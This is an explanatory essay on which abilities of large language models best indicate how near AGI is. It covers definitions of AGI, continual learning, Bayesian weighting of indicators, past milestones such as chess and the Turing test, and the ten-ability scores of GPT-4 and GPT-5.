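# Which faculties of large language models best indicate how near artificial general intelligence is

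## What artificial general intelligence means and how a language model learns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. People disagree about how near it is, and much of the disagreement now concerns large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, calculate, program and converse. Some observers conclude from how well these models reason that AGI is close or already here, while others think something basic is missing because the models retain so little or are slow to learn a new job.

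Both camps can find support in the models of late 2026. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct after running it through several independent checkers. Alpöge had steered the work for months, but most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October needed only a single prompt each, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann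 Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

If a user tells a language model that the firm's financial year starts in July, the model gets it right for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation the next morning, it assumes January again unless some piece of software has saved a note. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has complained about this kind of problem since 2025, after spending an estimated hundred-plus hours trying to build small production tools out of language models (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems (mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize), "but it can't be my video editor". Patel's explanation is that the models lack basic abilities to learn.

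### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used it for machines that would match or exceed the human brain in speed and complexity, could reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

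The people who made the term popular had not read Gubrud. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a title less contentious than the provisional "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the phrase. (Legg is also a co-author of Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues' *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper that puts the coinage in 2001.)

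Researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" partly in protest, because they thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, explains Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative because it implied that everyone else was working on something frivolous. Mitchell also describes how definitions came to exclude physical tasks. A test often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots kept failing at such tasks, and common definitions narrowed to mental tasks, then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

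### Three families of definition

Definitions now in use fall into three families, and a system could satisfy one of them years before another.

The broadest family of definitions compares the machine with the human mind. Google's version is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", as quoted by Fletcher and Khan (2026) in *Pathways to AGI*. Burnell and colleagues likewise treat a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans as the milestone. Fletcher and Khan object that such definitions don't specify whether the machine has to match the best human at each task, a randomly chosen person, or some average of humanity. The choice changes the threshold a great deal. An essay discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* compares models with individual people and concludes that AGI has arrived, because people credit one another with general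 intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide. That seems right about breadth of knowledge, but people credit one another with general intelligence partly because nearly all of them can learn a new job in a few months.

Other definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan describe a similar test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job and passes if the employer hires it without learning that it is a machine. Once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI" exists, a term he prefers to AGI. Fletcher and Khan also recount a leaked agreement under which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. A profit threshold has little to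 do with minds, since a narrow product that sold very well could reach it.

The remaining definitions use the ability to learn as the test of general intelligence. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, AGI meant systems that solve a variety of complex problems and can learn to solve new ones they had no knowledge of when they were built. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and the AI researcher François Chollet equates it with efficiency at acquiring skills. Under these definitions, a machine that had little knowledge but learned anything quickly might qualify, while one that did every present-day job because its makers had trained it in each would not.

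From here on, AGI has its first meaning, a system that matches a person across the whole range of mental tasks. Whether AI can automate AI research is a separate question that falls outside all three families, but it matters at least as much to forecasts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and general ability to follow from the research those systems then do. If that is correct, the system that most affects when AGI arrives could still lack some human abilities, such as editing a video.

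### The objection that no general intelligence exists

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities trade off against each other. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* describes the central trade-off, which Gopnik borrows from computer science, between exploiting (setting a goal, making a plan and acting on it) and exploring (ranging widely without committing to one). Young children learn fast and flexibly but plan badly, because their minds are changing so quickly. In a 2025 lecture, which the Santa Fe Institute announced as *Transmission versus truth*, Gopnik matched the trade-offs to stages of life,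 with exploration in childhood, exploitation in adulthood, and care and the passing on of culture in old age. In this scheme, language models are a means of cultural transmission.

Psychologists who believe in general intelligence point out that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many researchers attribute this to a common factor, which they call g. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, disputes that interpretation and sees IQ tests as snapshots of what a culture currently values. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general but maintains that some are more general than others.

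That concession is probably enough to keep the term usable. One can ask whether a machine matches people at everything people do without supposing that either has a single all-purpose ability. Trade-offs within one growing brain also may not apply to a machine whose makers can train several models and join them. Gopnik's objection is a stronger argument against ranking machines on a single scale of intelligence, because if abilities trade off against each other, a large gain in one is weak evidence about the rest.

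### How a language model comes to know things

A language model is a very large calculation, and its weights are the numbers inside it. A new model has random weights and produces gibberish. Training changes the weights in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), largely from the internet, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, or loss, from the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The program works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process on more text. The weights come to encode grammar, facts and habits of argument because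 these all help with prediction. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will have a smaller loss on sentences about France. On the podcast Limitless, in *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*, Patel repeated a description of internet text as the fossil fuel of AI, since it had built up over decades before anyone thought of using it this way.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems whose results a program can check, such as a mathematical puzzle with a known answer or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, the checker rewards the successful ones, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in those attempts more likely. This requires a quick, reliable checker but no demonstrated solutions. Mathematics in a language like Lean comes close to the ideal case, which helps explain the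 speed of progress there. According to Patel, models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while one in 2026 took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow.

Developers use the same method to teach office skills. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where language models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel read this as a sign that human-like learning was still some way off, because if it were close, there would be little point in building in such skills beforehand.

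When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and puts copies of the model on servers. Every user gets the same weights, and what a user types does not ordinarily change them. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compares the models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on tattooed notes and Polaroids.

Besides its weights, the model has a context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The model computes each new token from both the weights and the contents of the window. If the user puts a few examples of an invented code into the window, the model will often continue the code correctly, although its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning, and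 it improves performance only while the examples stay in the window.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, notes, stored files and instructions. It determines what goes into the window, runs the searches and programs that the model requests, and can save text for later use. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing model and scaffold together, since developers often keep the inner workings secret and results for a bare model would not show how the deployed system performs. They admit that this is awkward, because the same model scores as more intelligent in a better scaffold, much as a person would score as cleverer with a calculator.

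### What happens to a correction

The user's remark that the financial year starts in July enters the context window, and the model can apply it to every table and forecast while it remains there. In a long session the window fills up. The scaffold may then replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the correction survives only if the summary includes it. *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Patel as saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won optimisation after this happened, because the summary left out the reason for the change. The post's author had run into the same problem and thought the fixes were obvious.

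The window empties when the session ends. If the scaffold has written "financial year starts in July" to a file, it can paste that line into the next conversation, which works well for a fact this short. Patel's harder example is a writer's style. After Patel had rewritten enough paragraphs during a session, the model's suggestions became good, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. The LessWrong post replies that the user could collect such rewrites and put them into the window at the start of each session. This should recover a good part of the loss, but someone must choose the examples, and much of what an experienced colleague has picked up never took the form of examples.

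The correction could become part of the model only through a change to its weights, which the user cannot make. A developer might include the conversation in the training data of a later model, but one sentence about one firm's calendar would have little effect among trillions of tokens, and it would be false for most other firms. The firm could also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training that produces a private copy with altered weights. This takes a batch of examples and a separate training run, whereas a human bookkeeper needs to be told about July only once. Fine-tuning also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it trains on something new.

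### Faculties, skills and scores

The bookkeeper has a faculty, or part of one, that the model lacks here. A faculty is a broad mental ability, such as memory or reasoning, that many different tasks draw on. Researchers have published more than one list of faculties. A skill is competence at one kind of task, such as adding four-digit numbers or building a spreadsheet. A benchmark score is narrower still. It is the result a system got on a fixed set of test questions under particular conditions.

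People infer a faculty from a test score without noticing, and the inference can fail in several ways. Burnell and colleagues warn that test questions may have leaked into the training text, so a system may seem to reason when it is recalling answers, and that a test may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure. Quirks of format can raise or lower a score, and the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task. Mitchell has a related complaint about giving machines the bar exam. A person with a high mark can usually do many other things that the exam does not test, because those abilities tend to occur together in people, but a machine with the same mark may have few of them.

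Reinforcement learning makes it even easier for a model to have a skill without the underlying faculty. After enough practice in a simulated browser, a model may fill in web forms better than an office worker, yet need just as much practice with the next program, which the worker learns in an afternoon. Similarly, Fletcher and Khan note that an older program, Google's search engine, has surpassed any single human at recalling knowledge for at least a decade, and nobody has described it as AGI.

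A system has a jagged profile if some of its abilities are far above the human level and others are far below it. Averaging over such a profile can mislead badly. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. How much the weakness matters depends on the task. Poor retention from one conversation to the next did not prevent the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because an expert could keep track of the work for months and Lean could check each step. Patel's video editor, by contrast, would have to remember what the boss disliked last week.

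## What makes an ability a good sign that general intelligence is near

Forecasters will think AGI is much nearer if they look at the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude than if they look at Patel's attempts to get a video edited, although both involve the same generation of models. Which observation deserves more weight depends on what is being forecast and on how likely each would have been if AGI were still far away.

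### Three questions and three meanings of "near"

People who ask how near AGI is may mean a machine that matches a human mind across the board, one that does people's jobs, or one that automates AI research, and the forecasts for these can lie decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so part of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a single definition can move estimates by ten to 15 years. The word "labour" probably also made respondents think of employers, regulators and customers, who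 may take decades to adopt a technology that already works.

Forecasters interested in automated AI research watch for other signs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about which milestones would change their minds. Coding came up most often, eight times in the 22 transcripts that discussed milestones. One participant wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without mistakes. Others wanted a demonstration of autonomous research, even an unreliable one, or a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. Coding would be a strange milestone for someone comparing models with human minds, since most people cannot program.

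"Near" can mean that the gap between machine and person is small, that few inventions are missing, or that few years remain. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, address all three. GPT-5 scored 57% on a definition of AGI that Adam Khoja helped write, based on ten human abilities, which leaves a gap of 43 percentage points. The essay sorts the missing abilities by the size of advance each one needs: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By this count, lifelong learning needs one standard breakthrough, and the other missing abilities need only ordinary engineering. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

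*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six missing inventions: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It gives no date, on the grounds that progress in basic science is hard to predict.

The size of a gap is a poor guide to how long it will last. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 30%. In 2026 a model solved the one about fluid flow that Patel mentions. Small gaps can be harder to close. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, human experts get about 90%. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but a year later many leading models still scored in the high 80s.

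### Six tests for an indicator

An ability is necessary if no system could count as AGI without it, and sufficient if every system that had it would count. Khoja and Hiscott rely on necessity when they advise readers to look at where models fall short and ignore where they excel, because a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest part. Necessary abilities are easy to list, but sufficient ones are rare. The best candidate is probably the ability to learn anything a person can, as quickly as a person does, since a system with that ability could acquire whatever else it lacked.

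An ability can seem necessary only because people have no substitute for it. Someone who forgot everything overnight could not hold most jobs, but a language model with a good scaffold may manage some of them by reading its notes every morning. However, the substitute has to work for the whole range of tasks in question. Notes are a poor substitute for an editor's sense of which cuts the boss will dislike, even though they work for facts such as when the financial year starts.

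A good indicator must also be more likely to appear if AGI is near than if it is far. Many impressive abilities are poor indicators because they would have appeared in either case.

The ability must also be measurable. Researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues removed answer options from MMLU questions and found that GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. A test can also measure the wrong thing. In ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. Khoja and Hiscott report that models' scores fell sharply when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic. A person would hardly notice the difference. At least some of the failures that people had blamed on poor reasoning were probably failures of perception.

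Finally, an indicator is more useful if it gives early warning. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding such indicators. Experts list the milestones on the way to an event, graph which milestones depend on which, and pick out those that support many others. A past example is the training of many-layered neural networks by small repeated corrections, which arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Early warning trades off against sufficiency, because an ability that guaranteed AGI would arrive only when AGI did. If an ability arrives ten years earlier, there is plenty of time for something else to stall progress toward AGI.

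### How far a sign should move an estimate

Bayes' rule can quantify how well an observation separates a near AGI from a far one. Suppose "near" means that AGI will arrive within five years, and a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that it is near, or odds of 3 to 7. After a new observation, the forecaster multiplies the odds by the probability of that observation if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI is far. Every figure in the table is invented, and each row starts again from 30%.

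| Observation | Probability if near | Probability if far | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong factual knowledge | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 31% |
| Poor factual knowledge | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8% |
| No lifelong learning yet | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 19% |
| Lifelong learning arrives | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 68% |

In the last row, 3/7 times 5 is 15/7, so the new odds are 15 to 7, and 15 out of 22 is 68%.

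Factual knowledge is necessary for AGI, but having it barely changes the estimate, because models would have it whether or not AGI were near. Only its absence would be informative. The arrival of lifelong learning, by contrast, would raise the estimate by 38 points, while its current absence lowers it by 11.

This asymmetry arises because it should not be very surprising to find lifelong learning missing. If AGI is far off, it will probably be missing, and even if AGI is four years away, the invention may still be two years away. Its arrival, however, would be hard to explain if AGI were far off. On these figures, the forecaster expects to find it present with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, which is 22%. The possible revisions must average out to the forecaster's original 30%, so the less likely observation moves the estimate further. Here, there is a 22% chance of moving to 68% and a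 78% chance of moving to 19%.

Most people who say 30% today already know that current models do not learn on the job, and their estimate reflects this. Lowering it each time someone points out the problem would count the same fact more than once.

Two abilities that tend to appear together are weaker evidence than two independent ones. Suppose a model that keeps learning also remembers last month's conversations, and that this second ability, taken alone, has the same probabilities of 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is far. A model that can learn from experience will almost certainly remember some of it in either case. If the probabilities of good memory, given lifelong learning, are 0.95 and 0.90, the second ratio is only 1.06 and the estimate rises from 68% to 69%. Treating the abilities as independent would multiply the odds by five twice and give 91%. Much of the progress on separate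 benchmarks probably overlaps in this way. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in both spatial reasoning and the memory needed for navigation, and Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to improve many abilities at once.

Probabilities for a series of steps can be multiplied as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list the software, hardware and political steps required for AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, estimate each step's probability on that assumption, and multiply. Their estimates range from 16% to 95%, and the product is 0.4%. It is hard to take full account of the earlier successes when estimating the later steps, and failing to do so makes the product much too small. For example, if the software already worked, investors would be putting a lot of money into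 the hardware, so the later probabilities should be higher than they seem today.

### Chess, the Turing test and other past indicators

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs might one day be able to beat anyone at chess, but only if they had general intelligence. Such a program, he wrote, might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In the terms of the table, he gave world-class chess a probability close to zero in any world where general intelligence was far away.

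IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It had lost an earlier match to him, though it already played better than almost anyone else. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed that earlier match in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" It could produce an excellent next move, but it could not learn, form abstractions, or do anything else.

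Chess misled people because computers could substitute search for the faculties that human players use. Grandmasters can examine few positions, so they need judgement and planning, but a fast enough computer can examine a great many. Davis nonetheless thought Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis's argument explained who wins at chess for about a year, but it has held up longer as a description of what Deep Blue lacked.

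The Turing test looks harder to cheat, because the questioner can ask about anything. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, to replace the question of whether machines can think. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Forecasters treated the test as a serious milestone, and Cremer and Whittlestone mention a survey that asked experts when a machine would pass it. Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a model side by side. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

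GPT-4.5 still could not have learned a new job over three months. A five-minute Turing test is too short to reveal that, and extensive training in continuing human conversations turned out to be enough to do well on it without a human mind. Passing is not necessary for AGI either, since a very capable machine might be bad at pretending to be a person, or have been trained not to. A version lasting several months would be a far better indicator, because the judge could teach the candidate something in the first week and check in the last week whether it had learned it.

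Some past indicators have done better. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an article that suggested three canaries for AGI: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Such conversation systems reached the public within about two and a half years, and models were proving famous theorems four years after that. People who raised their estimates when they saw ChatGPT were right, even though ChatGPT was not AGI. Driving has been less informative because the driverless taxis that now carry passengers in several cities rely on systems built largely for driving, as Deep Blue was for chess.

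### Forecasting a faculty that shows no progress

The machine-learning researcher Christian Henning thinks nobody can predict when lifelong learning will arrive. Henning's essay *Continual Learning* starts from the same ten-ability definition that Khoja helped to write, in which long-term memory storage scored zero. It argues that lifelong learning is a prerequisite for general intelligence, that there has been no measurable progress towards it, and that forecasters can only predict when an ability will arrive if there is a trend to extend. Henning concludes that any confident date for AGI is an illusion.

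The premise that AGI requires lifelong learning is hard to deny if AGI means matching a person across the whole range of mental tasks, because people learn from experience. Henning distinguishes lifelong learning from memory. A home robot that recorded which plants it had watered would have memory, but it would need something more to get better at looking after plants. The premise is much weaker when the question is about jobs or AI research, where notes, retraining and human supervisors can partly make up for a lack of lifelong learning. So at most the argument makes one of the three dates unpredictable, the date when AI matches a person across all mental tasks.

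The claim of no measurable progress is probably the weakest of the three premises. It depends heavily on the measure, since a system that scores zero can improve a good deal before it reaches the lowest mark on the scale. Similarly, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Sarma and colleagues recount that the improvement turned out to be smooth when researchers looked at the probability the model gave to the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. Research on lifelong learning also has partial measures, such as how much of an old skill a network keeps after training on a new one. Henning wrote in late 2025 about GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero also describes models that are now more than a year old.

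The remaining premise, that prediction needs a trend, is too strong. Forecasters can also compare the missing invention with earlier ones and consider how many people are working on it. Khoja and Hiscott accept the same zero and still give dates, because they think the problem resembles the one that the first reasoning models solved, and because the largest AI companies are now working on it. But such forecasts depend heavily on a guess about how likely the breakthrough is each year. If that chance is a constant 5%, the probability of getting it within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If it is 30%, the probability is 83%. Both annual rates are invented, and it is hard to say what evidence available today would rule out either.

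The history of AI forecasts supports some of Henning's pessimism. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed forecasts. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked.

The part of the argument that holds up supports wide ranges for when AGI will arrive. It counts against Khoja's estimate, which puts 30 percentage points on 2029 and 2030, unless that estimate rests on more than a resemblance to one earlier breakthrough. It counts just as much against certainty that AGI is decades away, because an invention that gives no visible sign of approaching might arrive soon.

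### Measuring generality instead

Some researchers would rather stop looking for a decisive faculty. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs, and should drop the assumption that some inner property called intelligence explains the results. They show that models which rank higher on ARC-AGI do not reliably rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. (Votes have problems of their own. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model there that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the one it released.)

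Their basic definition of generality is a model's average success rate across all the tasks of interest, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. A model that always succeeds at proofs and succeeds at video editing a fifth of the time has a generality of 60% if the two tasks count equally, but 28% if editing has nine-tenths of the weight. The three questions arise again when choosing the weights. An economist would weight tasks by wages and an AI company by their importance to research, so the two would get different figures for the same model.

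Dhar and colleagues point out that two models may have the same average score although one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. They therefore plot success against difficulty and measure generality directly, as one divided by the spread of the successes around their average difficulty. A high value is supposed to indicate that a model handles the easier tasks and that its success rate then drops sharply as tasks get harder.

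This second measure cannot show by itself how near general intelligence is. By its formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder has a generality of 0.67. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 6 has a generality of only 0.24, although it can do everything the weaker model can and more. The plot also averages over tasks of equal difficulty, so a model that always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the other half looks the same as one that succeeds half the time at each. Current models are much more like the first, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use one for a job.

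The argument does succeed against a single scale of intelligence. Dhar and colleagues point out that overlap between tasks could explain why success at one goes with success at another, even if there is no general faculty. But someone can think lifelong learning is a bottleneck without believing in a general faculty. They need only think that many different tasks require learning on the job, and that a model that can't do this will fail at them for that reason. A broad set of tasks would reveal the failures, but a forecaster would still have to find their common cause before counting how many inventions were missing.

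In a thought experiment in the paper, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another searches for a general "athletic intelligence" that does not exist. The third succeeds by training the robot on all three sports. But this engineer knew from the start that the robot would have to play polo, and most jobs eventually involve a task that nobody planned for. If tennis were added the following year, a human player would learn it over a few weekends, while the robot would need the engineer to train it again.

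## Scoring models against a list of human faculties

Evaluators can't list every task that a generally intelligent machine will face, so they can instead test a model for the mental abilities people bring to unfamiliar tasks, which psychologists have worked to identify for more than a century. This approach is suited to judging whether a machine matches a human mind, but it is much less informative about jobs or AI research.

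### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Khoja helped to write, is the most developed attempt so far to score models against a list of human faculties. It lists ten abilities and sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult. Contributors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the list.

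That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists, starts from the finding that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some pairs correlate more closely than that. Two vocabulary tests, for example, will usually correlate better with each other than either does with a test of mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists find such clusters with a statistical technique called factor analysis. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, about 16 broad ones above them, and the general factor g at the top. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it.

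Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each one 10% of the total. They split each ability's ten points among narrower skills, and a model gets points by reaching a pass mark. In science, a model gets both available points for the top grade in two of three subjects on the AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. A top grade in the third subject adds nothing. For induction, the model completes patterns in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard human test, once in words and once in pictures. On each version, it gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th.

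The memory tests are strict. In one, the tester gives the model a 3,000-word story, then asks about the plot in a new session after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience. The model cannot use internet search or other outside tools, although people disagree about whether a model's tools should count as part of its memory.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
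| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from mathematics and reasoning, and another ten came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. GPT-5 earned its four retrieval points by producing ideas and words fluently, but it invented too many facts to earn the retrieval points that depend on accuracy.

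These scores date from 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model has since reached at least one of the pass marks. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of five tests, including one about reading scientific charts. GPT-5.1 got 69.5% on the chart test, but Gemini 3 Pro got 81.4% in November 2025, according to Google figures that Fourati (2025) reproduces in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Models' abilities are probably still uneven, though, as Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* when Claude Opus 4.6 was current.

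GPT-5 already scored full marks in mathematics, where the hardest questions are competition problems and university-level calculus and probability. A model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points. This cap is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a machine has every ability an educated adult has, because extra skill in one ability does not make up for the lack of another.

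Pass marks can also hide progress. To earn the four points for not making things up, a model must answer the short factual questions in SimpleQA without searching the internet and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them. A model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would be far more useful but would still get zero.

A typical educated adult's score is also unclear. Full marks for induction require performance at the 90th percentile, and the top AP grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile of students who take the exam. Three points are for producing images and short videos, which most people cannot do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. So GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to matching an average graduate.

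### How the weighting decides the answer

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine, and they say other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 scores 90% if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count, but 48% if the three memory abilities make up half of the total and the other seven share the rest.

Even with equal weights, an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores. They recommend publishing the ten separate results alongside the total.

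Other kinds of average can penalise weak abilities more than the arithmetic mean does. One option is to take the square root of each score, average the roots, and square the result. GPT-5's scores, as percentages of the available points, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their square roots average about 7.0, which gives 49%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 57%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero. How close GPT-5 appears to be to AGI therefore depends on the choice of average.

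Fourati's proposal is to combine the whole range of such averages. The formula for ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The ordinary average has p = 1, the square-root version has p = ½, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Negative values penalise weak scores even more. Fourati then averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

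Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-4 gets a coherence score of 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table, but this hardly affects the result. The geometric mean, which Fourati reports as 16%, depends more on how the formula treats zeros. One of the scores is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero, so the formula replaces any zero with one millionth. If that floor were a million times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 4%. The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor and would be about 22% with a true zero.

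Fourati argues that the lower score is more realistic because it is closer to results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of the coloured-grid puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because the comparison uses a different test for each model, and there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles solved to equal a percentage of general intelligence.

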